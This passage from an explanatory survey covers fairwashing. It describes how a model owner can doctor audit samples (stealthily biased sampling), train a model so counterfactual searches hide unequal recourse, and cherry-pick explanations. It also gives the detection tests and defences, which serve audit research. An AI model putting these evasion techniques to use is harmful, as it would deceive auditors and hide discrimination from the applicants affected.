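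In the loan example, the lender needs ten fewer approved men and ten more refused men in its sample. With crude selection, it drops ten approved men at random, who earn 65,000 on average, and adds ten refused men, who earn 15,000 on average. This lowers income by 50,000 on average for a tenth of the men, or by 5,000 averaged over all of them. With stealthy selection, it drops the ten men who only just got their loans, who earn between 30,000 and 40,000, and adds ten who only just missed out, who earn between 27,500 and 30,000. The average drop for that tenth is then 6,250, or 625 averaged over all the men. The lender does the reverse with the women, replacing ten who narrowly missed out with ten who narrowly succeeded.

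With many features per person, the lender needs a computer to find the best swaps. Fukuchi and colleagues turn the task into a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard type of problem in which one sends goods through a network as cheaply as possible. A solver takes a few seconds for a few thousand records but becomes impractical at around 10,000. Yamamoto and Hara (2025), in *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, removed most of this obstacle with an approximation that is about ten times as fast on large data sets and produces samples of similar quality. (The same kind of selection also works on the background data for SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each feature contributes to a decision.)

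### Why a standard test misses the selection

The auditor in the loan example has 200 records of her own from the same population. They include income and sex but no decisions, because the lender keeps its criteria secret. She therefore can't compute the gap herself and can only check whether the people in the published sample look like a fair cross-section of applicants.

She uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of people in each sample who earn a given income or less, and finds the income level where the two shares differ most. If that difference is bigger than chance would plausibly produce, the test rejects the idea that both samples come from the same population. Fukuchi and colleagues set the test to reject 5% of honestly drawn samples by mistake, and ran it on everyone together, on the men alone and on the women alone.

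The model refuses exactly the men who earn less than 30,000, so if it refused 40% of the men in a sample, 40% of them must earn less than that. The true share is 30%, and the lender can't avoid this difference of 0.10, whichever records it picks. But with about 100 men in each sample, the test rejects the lender's sample only if the difference exceeds about 0.19, because smaller differences often arise by chance.

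In 100 repetitions, all three tests rejected the stealthy samples about 5% of the time, no more often than they would reject honest ones. They rejected crude samples more often when applied to one sex at a time. This makes sense because stealthy selection distorts only a narrow band of incomes around the cut-off, while crude selection distorts the whole range, which gives random variation more places to push the difference over the limit.

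The result depends heavily on the sample size. With about 370 men in each sample, the limit falls to 0.10, and the test would detect either kind of selection at least half the time. The auditor would need a larger reference sample as well as more published records.

The lender also had little freedom in this example, since it could safely show equal approval rates only at 60%, halfway between the true rates. Fukuchi and colleagues then tried a model that approves loans at random, with a probability that rises with income. Now the lender could show almost any common approval rate between 25% and 95% without noticeably raising the test's rejection rate. Some men got a loan while others with the same income didn't, so the lender could publish more of the refused men without changing the distribution of incomes. Something similar probably happens whenever a model uses facts that the auditor can't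 see, since its decisions then look partly random to her.

Fukuchi and colleagues also prove a limit on how well the test can detect a doctored sample. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the auditor receives an honest or a doctored sample, and she uses the test to guess which one she has. Their theorem puts an upper limit on how much better than chance her guesses can be. The limit is the Wasserstein distance between honest and doctored samples, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of published records, plus a term that becomes negligible for large samples. Stealthy selection makes this distance small, which lowers the limit.

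The proof assumes that the honest distribution is "flat", meaning that only a small share of people can fall within any small range of values. Incomes that follow a smooth curve satisfy this, but marital status doesn't, because many people share the same value. The theorem also covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so a different test might do better. It assumes the auditor knows the honest distribution perfectly, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has limits even under ideal conditions.

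### Court and census records

For a more realistic trial, Fukuchi and colleagues imagined that the owner of COMPAS, the software behind the Florida risk scores, wanted to hide its racial bias. They used 5,278 records with eight features each and treated a medium or high risk score as the positive decision. The owner chose 2,000 records from a pool of 4,000, and the auditor kept the other 1,278 for comparison.

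They didn't run a formal test this time because they had found the available tests for many features at once too weak. Instead they checked whether the Wasserstein distance between the published records and the auditor's was larger than for honest samples. When the owner gave 60% of each racial group a medium or high score, the distances for stealthy samples were indistinguishable from those for honest ones, while the distances for crude samples were larger. Better tests may exist by now. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) describes one that performed consistently well on a range of benchmarks without tuning.

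For Adult Income, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 10,000 census records. The owner then chose 2,000 records from another 20,000, and the auditor had the remaining 18,842. They report the same pattern as on COMPAS. Lafargue and colleagues, in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, later reran the original code and got these figures:

| Sample | Gap | Distance, everyone | Distance, one sex | Distance, the other sex |
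|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.182 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 35.0 |
| Crude | 0.024 | 23.2 | 23.3 | 37.9 |
| Stealthy | 0.071 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 35.5 |

Within each sex, the stealthy sample is about as far from the auditor's records as an honest sample is. With both sexes combined, it is slightly further away than the crude sample, but the original run had the opposite order (23.6 for the stealthy sample and 23.9 for the crude one), so the difference is probably noise. On this data set, stealth had a modest benefit, but it also left a gap of 0.071, about three times the crude sample's.

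### A supervisor who holds the full data

The main study by Lafargue and colleagues adds a third party, a supervisor such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert. The owner gives a sample to an auditor, who only checks whether it meets a fairness standard. The supervisor can later obtain the owner's full data, including the decisions, and check whether the sample was representative.

The study measures fairness by the disparate impact ratio, the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Our lender's ratio in the loan example is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. The study requires at least 0.8, a threshold that comes from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment regulations. Under this rule, agencies look for groups whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). According to Law360's *EEOC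 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These probably include the four-fifths rule, so the rule may be withdrawn.

The researchers trained a neural network on each of seven data sets: Adult Income, five newer collections of US census records, and a synthetic set about bank account fraud. They gave the supervisor seven tests. Six use the Wasserstein distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between distributions, applying each measure once to complete records and once to group and decision alone. The seventh is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the decisions. For the distance-based tests, the supervisor draws many random samples from the full data and rejects the owner's sample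 if it lies unusually far from the full data compared with those samples.

The owner had eight ways to doctor the data. Some altered people's details, and these were easy to catch because the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if a sample contains a record that the full data lacks. The most successful methods used only genuine records, either making some more likely to appear in the sample or replacing some with copies of others.

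Reaching 0.8 without detection often proved impossible, so the researchers looked for the highest ratio that would pass all seven tests. They started from a target ratio of 1, drew 100 samples, and lowered the target by 0.05 whenever none of them passed. This assumes an owner who knows which tests the supervisor will use. The best results for samples of 10% and 20% of the full data were:

| Data set | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
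|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On four of the seven data sets, the owner couldn't get the ratio near 0.8 at either sample size. Two of the three successes started from a true ratio of almost 0.7, so they needed only a small change. The third, bank account fraud, started much lower, but only about 1% of its cases are positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains only about 20. Exchanging a few of those changes the ratio greatly and leaves nearly all the records unchanged.

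With images, the owner could exaggerate fairness more without detection. The researchers trained three networks to label photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, and compared people with and without heavy make-up. The true ratios were about 0.35. With 10% samples, the owner could usually reach 0.95 undetected, even when the supervisor compared features that a neural network had extracted from the pictures. With 20% samples, the highest ratios the owner could reach undetected fell to between 0.4 and 0.7.

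### Why larger samples and several tests help

Random variation shrinks as a sample grows, and a cheating owner needs that variation as cover. In fact, our lender could do without any clever selection. It could draw 100 honest random samples from a large file and publish the one with the smallest gap. For samples of 200, the gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 · 0.3 / 100 + 0.5 · 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.068.

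The smallest gap in 100 such draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, or 0.2 − 2.5 · 0.068 ≈ 0.03. If the lender had to publish 2,000 records, the standard deviation would be 0.021 and the smallest gap about 0.15. The owner can redraw freely. In the experiments by Lafargue and colleagues, finding an undetected sample took a median of four draws when one existed.

Several tests help because a sample that is close to the truth by one measure can be far from it by another. The stealthy sample in the loan example has no men at all who earn between 30,000 and 40,000, where an honest sample of 100 men would have about ten. Fewer than one honest sample in 30,000 would have none. The Wasserstein distance is small anyway, because the replacements earn only a little less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence ignores how far people have moved and depends on how much more or less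 common each income has become. For the men in the example, the two measures come to:

| Selection | Wasserstein distance, per man | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| Stealthy | 625 | 0.20 |

An owner who minimises one measure does badly on the other, so a supervisor can better limit cheating by checking both. Adding similar tests helps little. When the researchers dropped the two tests based on maximum mean discrepancy, the best undetected ratios hardly changed, except for 20% samples of the fraud data, where the best ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

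More tests also mean more false alarms. The study treats a sample as manipulated if it fails any one of the seven tests, and each test wrongly rejects 5% of honest samples. If the tests were independent, together they would reject 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of honest samples. The tests overlap a lot, so the real rate is probably well below 30%, but a supervisor would need to know it before accusing a company of fraud.

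### How the two studies fit together

Fukuchi and colleagues concluded that this kind of fraud is very hard to detect. But when Lafargue and colleagues tried the stealthy method from 2019 on Adult Income, only five of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests. All five were 10% samples, and the best had a ratio of 0.47.

The difference arises mainly because the supervisor can see more than the auditor could. In the 2019 experiments, the auditor had no decisions to compare, so the owner could change the approval rates freely as long as the people looked typical. The supervisor has the decisions, and several of the seven tests use only group and decision, which are what the owner has to change to make the ratio look better. The supervisor also compares the sample with the full data, whereas the auditor in the loan example had only 200 records.

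Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the stealthy method was also at a disadvantage, because it always aims for equal approval rates rather than a smaller improvement. One of the most successful methods in their study, which reached 0.54 on Adult Income, adjusts how likely each combination of group and decision is to appear in the sample. It selects people more crudely but has a less ambitious target. Against a supervisor with the full data, aiming for a modest improvement seems to matter more than choosing the right individuals.

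A journalist or a rejected applicant who has only a small set of records for comparison and no decisions would therefore still struggle to detect a doctored sample. A regulator who can demand the full data would have much less difficulty, but could also compute the true ratio directly and would need the tests only to establish whether the company doctored its sample. The tests matter most as a deterrent, when auditors normally see a sample and the full data comes out only in a dispute.

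Taking the choice of sample away from the model's owner would be simpler. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let a company freely select the data, and to keep the right to request more. If the auditor picks application numbers at random from a complete list, the company cannot secretly choose a favorable sample.

Even then, the sample describes only the model that made those decisions, and the company may replace it afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse a new model could be if it had to repeat the old decisions on the audited records but could decide all other cases freely. Suppose our lender has 1,000 applicants and the auditor checks 200 of them. The lender could widen the gap with 400 changes, by approving the 150 refused men and refusing the 250 approved women. Even if the auditor picks the best people to check, she can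 block at most 200 of these changes. The other 200 would each add 1/500 to the gap, so it could still grow by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6.

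## A model trained to hide unequal routes to approval

A counterfactual explanation describes the changes that would get a rejected applicant the loan, and a program has to search for them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a model's owner can train the model to mislead that search. An auditor who runs the search sees about equally demanding advice for rejected men and women. But if the owner first makes a small secret change to the men's records, the same search gives the men much easier advice.

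### Recourse and its cost

A rejected person's recourse is the set of changes that would get her accepted, and the cost of recourse is the size of those changes. A common measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adds up the results. If the spread is 10,000 for income and 12 months for loan length, then earning 5,000 more and repaying 6 months sooner has a cost of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The formula doesn't account for how hard it is for a particular person to earn more, and Slack and colleagues admit that their distance measure is ad hoc.

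A model is recourse fair if

|average cost for rejected women − average cost for rejected men| ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the auditor picks. Our lender does badly here. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000, rejected women are on average 25,000 short of their bar and rejected men only 15,000 short of theirs.

Making approvals fairer doesn't necessarily close the gap in recourse. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) applied three standard fairness corrections to credit models on five data sets. One of them, which gives some training records more weight than others, tended to widen the gap.

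### How the search works, and where it gets stuck

Let x be the applicant's record and x′ an altered version of it. The program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

G(x′) = λ · (1 − f(x′))² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's score, between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means approval. The first term is large when the score is far from 1, and d(x, x′) measures how large the changes are. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

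The program starts at the applicant's own record, works out which small change lowers G fastest, makes it, and repeats. It stops where every small change would raise G. If the model still refuses the record at that point, the program doubles λ and tries again. (Slack and colleagues call such methods hill-climbing, although here the program goes downhill.)

The trouble is that G can have several low points. Suppose an applicant asks to repay over 30 months, and the term is the only thing the program may change. An invented model scores this request 0.15. Each month less adds 0.05 to the score until it levels off at 0.55, at 22 months. The score is also 0.55 for any term of 32 months or more. With λ = 400 and distance measured in months:

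| Term | Score | 400 · (1 − score)² | G if the record says 30 | G if the record says 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.55 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 81 | 89 | 90 |
| 26 | 0.35 | 169 | 173 | 174 |
| 29 | 0.20 | 256 | 257 | 258 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 289 | 289 | 290 |
| 31 | 0.15 | 289 | 290 | 289 |
| 32 | 0.55 | 81 | 83 | 82 |
| 33 | 0.55 | 81 | 84 | 83 |

From 30 months, a step to 29 lowers G and a step to 31 raises it. The program therefore shortens the loan, and G keeps falling until 22 months, where the program stops and advises the applicant to repay eight months sooner. A term of 32 months would have been better, with a G of 83 instead of 89, but the program didn't reach it because G rises slightly at 31.

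If the record shows 31 months, the first step leads to 32, and the program stops there. The applicant actually asked for 30, so this recourse requires a change of two months. Without the one-month error in the record, the change would be four times as large.

### Training the model to have the right humps

An ordinary model may have such humps by accident, but Slack and colleagues train a model to have them where its owner wants. In their loan illustration, the search finds that a rejected man and a rejected woman need similarly large changes to be approved. The owner then alters the man's recorded age by half a year and reruns the search, which finds a much smaller change that would get him approved. An auditor who runs the search on the true records would not find this easier route.

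The man's easier advice is genuine. Slack and colleagues measure the size of the changes it requires from his true record, and the model approves the altered record that the search ends on. The woman's advice is valid too. An owner could also favour men by picking among several valid counterfactuals for each applicant, but with this attack the owner can show the auditor both the model and the search program. The owner keeps secret only a list of small numbers, one per feature, that they add to every rejected man's record. Slack and colleagues call this list δ.

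The paper doesn't report what happens if the owner adds δ to women's records. Adding it may well help women too, in which case the discrimination lies in whose records the owner alters.

Training has two stages. The first finds δ and a preliminary model together. It rewards the model for predicting real outcomes accurately and for approving rejected men once δ is added, and it penalises a large δ. The second stage keeps δ fixed and continues to train the model. It still rewards accuracy, but it also penalises the model if men with δ need large changes to be approved, or if the average change needed without δ differs between men and women. A further constraint requires that men with δ need smaller changes than women.

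The second stage has a technical difficulty. To adjust the model, the owner must know how the search's stopping point moves when a model parameter changes, and the search is a long series of steps with no simple formula. But at the stopping point, x*, the slope of G is zero, and it must still be zero after the parameter changes. For a single feature and a single parameter θ, this gives

dx*/dθ = − (∂²G/∂x′∂θ) / (∂²G/∂x′²).

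The numerator is how much the parameter changes G's slope at the stopping point. The denominator is G's curvature there, and the stopping point moves less when the curvature is greater. The owner only needs to know G and where the search stopped, so the same method works against search programs that choose their steps differently.

### Results for four search methods

Slack and colleagues trained neural networks on two data sets. *Communities and Crime* describes American communities with 99 features, and the model predicts whether they have violent crime. A prediction of low risk is the positive decision, and majority-black communities are the disadvantaged group. In *German Credit*, women are the disadvantaged group, and the search could change 7 of the 27 features.

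They attacked four search methods. The first is Wachter's algorithm, described above. The second is a sparse variant, which adds a penalty that favours changing few features. The third, the prototypes method, also pulls the counterfactual towards the nearest approved case. The fourth, DiCE, produces several different counterfactuals, so they generated four and kept the closest.

| Data set and method | Cost, disadvantaged group | Cost, favoured group | Cost, favoured group with δ | Times cheaper | Accuracy |
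|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 | 80.9% |
| Communities, sparse | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 | 77.9% |
| Communities, prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 | 79.2% |
| Communities, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 | 81.1% |
| German, Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.8 | 72.0% |
| German, sparse | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0 | 70.5% |
| German, prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 2.2 | 69.0% |
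| German, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0 | 71.2% |

In seven of the eight results, the changes needed for approval shrank by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The eighth result, a factor of 20, is an outlier, though the paper's headline range is 2 to 20. Slack and colleagues suggest that Wachter's algorithm was the easiest to manipulate because its objective is the simplest, and that 99 features give an attacker more options than 7.

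Ordinary models were 81.2% accurate on Communities and Crime and 71.1% accurate on German Credit. According to the paper's introduction, the attack does not reduce accuracy. This is roughly true for Wachter's algorithm and DiCE, but accuracy on Communities and Crime fell by 3.3 points for the sparse variant.

Two of the German Credit rows contain errors. For example, the averages for the prototypes method differ by 3.47, but the paper gives the disparity as 0.06. Adding δ also made the changes needed for approval about 1.5 times smaller with an ordinary model on German Credit, so the training doesn't account for all of the 2.2-fold reduction.

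The Communities and Crime results are more convincing. With ordinary models, δ barely changed the cost of recourse or raised it slightly. The manipulation also narrowed the gap between the groups, from 3.59 to 0.37 for Wachter's algorithm and from 24.41 to 6.99 for DiCE, though a strict auditor might still object to the DiCE gap.

The manipulated model closed the gap partly by making things worse for everybody. Under Wachter's algorithm, an ordinary model gave the two groups average costs of 22.70 and 19.11, and the manipulated one raised both to over 35. Only communities with the secret change escaped the increase. (*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) studies a related attack, which makes recourse more expensive by adding records to the training data.)

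For Wachter's algorithm on Communities and Crime, the secret change adds up to 0.80 standard deviations across all 99 features, which would be hard to notice. For the sparse variant on German Credit, it adds up to 2.50 standard deviations across seven features, an average of more than a third each. Anyone who compared the altered records with the originals would notice a change that large.

Checking for unrealistic advice wouldn't reveal the attack either. When Slack and colleagues compared the counterfactuals with real approved cases, the ones found with δ were outliers less often than the ones found without it. The attack also worked on the much larger Adult Income data, where it reduced the size of the changes DiCE recommended by a factor of 2.1.

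### Three defences and what they cost

The first defence changes where the search starts. Slack and colleagues tried three other starting points on Communities and Crime: the average approved case, a random point, and the applicant's record with random noise added. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, which makes it much larger than δ.

| Search method | Usual start | Average approved case | Random point | Record plus noise |
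|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 20.1 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Sparse | 2.3 | 1.15 | 7.4 | 1.04 |
| Prototypes | 2.6 | 0.74 | 1.12 | 0.82 |

The figures again show by what factor δ shrank the changes needed for approval, so a figure below 1 means the attack backfired. Noise worked well for all three methods. A random start made the attack on the sparse variant three times as strong, so randomness alone isn't enough. On German Credit, all three starting points kept the figures below 1.4 for these methods, and noise wasn't consistently the best, although the paper says it was.

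Adding noise to the search doesn't change a model's predictions. Slack and colleagues say noise reduces accuracy because the model's accuracy under Wachter's algorithm fell to 75.3%, but that loss seems to come from training a manipulated model against the noisy search. If so, only a cheating owner would lose accuracy. An honest owner would lose consistency, since two identical applicants could get different advice.

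Noise also makes it harder to check the advice by rerunning the search. An auditor who has a man's rejection letter and his true record could see whether a rerun gives the same advice, but if the search is random, a mismatch proves nothing unless the owner has recorded the random numbers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies a similar substitution, in which a developer answers a query with the model's output for a different input. It trains a detector on about 1,050 models to recognise such answers one at a time.

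The second defence is to let the search change fewer features. Slack and colleagues removed features at random, ten at a time, from 99 down to 59, and the attack stopped finding easy routes to approval, with little effect on accuracy. This has little downside for the model's owner but may disadvantage applicants, because their easiest route to approval could depend on a feature that the search can no longer change.

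Using a simpler model with a quarter of the parameters also made the attack much weaker, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%, and few lenders would accept that loss to reassure an auditor. According to a caption in the paper, smaller models hide bias better, but this looks like a mistake.

### Searches that don't follow a slope

Slack and colleagues exclude two methods, MACE and FACE, from their attack because neither uses gradient descent. MACE uses a logic solver, which can rule out every closer counterfactual before it returns one.

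The secret change is useless against an exact search of this kind. On the man's true record, the search returns the nearest point that the model approves, so no approved point it returns for the altered record can be nearer to his true record. In the loan term example, an exact search returns 32 months whether the record lists 30 or 31. This argument covers only methods that find the nearest point. FACE looks for a route through existing records, so the attack as designed doesn't apply to it, but nobody has shown that a different attack couldn't manipulate it.

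Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, prove a related limit: changing a record by some amount can't change its distance to the nearest approved point by more than that amount. The advice can still change abruptly. An applicant halfway between two approval regions might be told to borrow for longer or for less time depending on a trivial detail, with almost the same size of change required either way. They propose giving people several different counterfactuals.

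Exact search takes more computing power, as *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) points out, and it works only for certain models. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver-based method that guarantees the nearest counterfactual for decision trees and for neural networks built from straight-line pieces. The networks that Slack and colleagues trained use a smooth curve (tanh) instead, so that guarantee wouldn't apply to them directly. An owner who wanted to avoid exact checks could therefore choose such a network. Another drawback is that the nearest approved point tends to lie right at the edge of approval. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that a slight change to the model can invalidate such a point.

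### Little testing since 2021

Research on robust counterfactuals has mostly addressed a different problem. Of the 35 methods Jiang and colleagues list, 18 deal with models that change after the applicant gets her advice. Only five deal with small changes to the applicant's record, including the work by Slack and colleagues.

Nobody seems to have tested the attack in 2025 or 2026. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compares eight methods under eight kinds of model change, and the best kept over 99% of its counterfactuals valid under every kind. That helps an applicant whose advice might stop working when the model changes, but it wouldn't show her that someone with a nearly identical record got advice that was easier to follow. *DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) adds a stability term to DiCE and uses German Credit among other data. However, it adds noise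 to the finished counterfactual, whereas the attack alters the record before the search begins. Leofante and Potyka did alter the record, and their method's advice changed less than DiCE's, but they used random noise, whereas a model's owner would choose the most damaging change available.

The most useful recent result for an auditor is probably Cavus and Yardimci's comparison of search methods. They found significant differences in recourse gaps between three search methods (p = 0.014 for the size of the changes) but not between three types of model (p = 0.058). With only five data sets, a p-value so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 doesn't rule out an effect of model type. Still, a small gap under one search method is weak evidence that the gap is small under another.

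Slack and colleagues trained each manipulated model to fool one search method that the model's owner knew in advance. They consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their tests. They leave open whether a model trained to fool one method would also fool the others. Until that is known, an auditor has good reason to run a second search method without announcing which one.

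## Choosing which counterfactual to disclose

A lender can mislead applicants without altering its model or its data. Most refusals have several true counterfactual explanations, and the lender chooses which one to send. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a lender who refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked for two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan.

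Everything Bob told Alice was true, and his advice worked. He only had to leave something out.

### Many true explanations for one decision

Different explanation methods, or even two runs of the same method, can explain one decision differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) noted in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a decision can have several counterfactuals, and that a varied selection may help people more than the closest one. Bordt and colleagues tested a common type of black-box model on the German Credit dataset and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

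Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much a model's owner can control an explanation by choosing among counterfactual methods. They ran ten methods on 40 data sets with two types of model, explaining 200 decisions each time. By choosing the method for each decision, an owner could keep 99.6% of features out of the explanation on average, and could bring in 62–63% of them. In the Adult Income data set, for example, the model predicted that a 26-year-old widow would earn less than $50,000. One method's counterfactual was a 39-year-old man with a master's degree, while two others changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614.

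The 99.6% is less impressive than it seems, because the method with the shortest explanations changed only about 15% of the features and so left out about 85% even without the other nine methods. The figure also applies to one feature at a time, and an owner who wants to hide a bias against women may have to avoid marital status as well as sex. But an owner who needs to avoid only one feature can nearly always do so.

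*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to control which counterfactual is disclosed. The model's owner can switch to another method, change the settings of the current one, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gives a convenient counterfactual. Some programs make this very easy. DiCE, for example, accepts a list of the features it may change, so if a lender leaves sex off the list, no counterfactual will mention it. Someone who writes the explanations but has no authority over the model could also do all of this.

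Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies how SHAP's output for the same query varies between runs, because model training and SHAP's sampling of background data both involve randomness.

Honest developers also have to choose. Brughmans and colleagues cite interviews in which 84% of practitioners said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. They had no agreed way to decide between these explanations, so they used the method they knew best.

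### Motives other than hiding discrimination

Fairwashing is the best-studied reason to pick a convenient explanation, but Goethals and colleagues list several others, including avoiding blame. In a version of the example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, the maker of a self-driving car that crashed could point to a bad road or a human error and leave out that the car braked late. The claim about the road may still be true.

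Another motive is money. A recruitment site could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got an interview with Python on her CV, so that it can sell the ad space next to that message to a company that teaches Python. A hospital might favour explanations that point towards expensive treatments, and an insurer those that point towards cheap ones. Platforms could keep users engaged by giving each group explanations that fit its existing beliefs.

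A model's owner may also want to influence public opinion. Suppose an organisation that favours strict immigration rules has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. It could publicise the explanations that mention language skills and work history, and omit the ones that mention government support. Many readers would mistake these explanations of the model for facts about society.

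A lender could choose which counterfactuals to disclose in order to discourage unwanted applicants. It could tell the people it likes to borrow slightly less, and tell everyone else to double their income. This has much the same effect as the model that Slack and colleagues trained, but an auditor who reran the search for counterfactuals would find the easier advice that the lender withheld.

Goethals and colleagues present all of these as hypothetical scenarios. They add that some owners might select explanations with good intentions, for instance to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, but they doubt that unregulated companies should have that power even then.

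### When a choice counts as cherry-picking

Somebody always has to choose which explanation to disclose, so an auditor needs a way to tell a dishonest choice from an arbitrary one. In Hinns and colleagues' approach, the owner specifies which models and explanation methods it considers and a criterion for ranking the results, including a rule for ties. The models and methods produce a set of candidate explanations for each applicant. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the candidate that the owner's criterion ranks first. If a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that makes a run repeatable) counts as a separate method.

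Their main example is a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. The model refused her a loan, and the search found five changed versions of her record that it would approve:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 25,000 | woman | temporary | 30 | | |
| Candidate 1 | 28,000 | man | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
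| Candidate 2 | 30,000 | woman | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Candidate 3 | 26,000 | woman | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Candidate 4 | 35,000 | man | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Candidate 5 | 30,000 | man | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender's criterion is to change as few features as possible, it has to choose candidate 1 and tell her that her gender mattered. Sending her candidate 3 instead would be cherry-picking.

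But the lender could also rank the candidates by distance. To make the features comparable, it rescales income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the six rows, and counts a change of gender or job type as 1. The two leading candidates then have distances of

candidate 1: √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044  
candidate 3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025.

Candidate 3 is now selected, and it does not change gender. Both criteria are standard, so a lender can look at the candidates first and then announce whichever criterion selects the one it wants. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, meaning that the owner withholds part of the real procedure, in this case the criterion it started with.

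The second ranking is also very sensitive to details. In the table, incomes span 10,000 euros and ages span five years, so one year of age counts as much as 2,000 euros. If a year counted for more than about 2,830 euros, candidate 1 would win. Candidate 1 would also win if candidates 2 and 5, which lose under either criterion, were deleted, because the ages would then span only two years. If the lender instead added up the scaled changes, candidates 1 and 3 would tie at 1.3. Choosing the closest counterfactual is therefore not a definite rule until these details are fixed.

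Taken literally, the definition of cherry-picking also excludes a lender whose real criterion is "never mention gender", because its explanations would always rank first by that criterion. Hinns and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the criterion is sound and that the owner fixed it without regard to the results, but they don't say what would make a criterion fair.

### Detection with code, models and seeds

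How much an auditor can detect depends on her access to the explanation procedure. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, she gets the code, the models, the stated criterion and all the seeds.

In their test of this level, Bob explains a random forest's predictions on the Adult Income dataset. He runs DiCE with ten seeds to get ten candidate counterfactuals per person, and secretly avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status. First he claims to have sent everyone the closest candidate. Alice, now the auditor, catches him by rerunning his code on ten cases and finding closer candidates that he passed over.

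Bob then claims instead that he sent the candidate with the fewest changes. These counts are small whole numbers, so candidates often tie. Alice checks the first ten cases and finds nothing wrong, because no other candidate needed fewer changes than the one Bob sent. When she checks the first 100, she finds eight in which another candidate did need fewer.

A larger sample would solve this particular problem. If 8% of cases expose Bob, the chance that ten randomly picked cases include none of them is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, but with 36 cases it falls to 5%. Requiring Bob to commit to a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as taking the lowest seed, would also help, because each tie would then have only one permitted winner.

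Neither remedy detects choices that Bob doesn't declare. He may have tried a thousand seeds and reported the ten that suited him, and Alice would still reproduce those ten perfectly. She can confirm by rerunning the code that his answers follow from the procedure he declared, but not that he tried nothing else.

If an auditor can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the owner's explanations and test the model for discrimination herself. In the loan example, she could enter candidate 1 once as a man and once as a woman. If the model refuses only the woman, gender affects its decision. Candidate 1 alone can't establish this because it also changes income.

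### Detection when the seeds are missing

An auditor with partial access lacks part of the procedure, such as the model or the seeds. She might hope that a cherry-picked explanation would be noticeably worse than an honestly chosen one, for example by requiring more changes.

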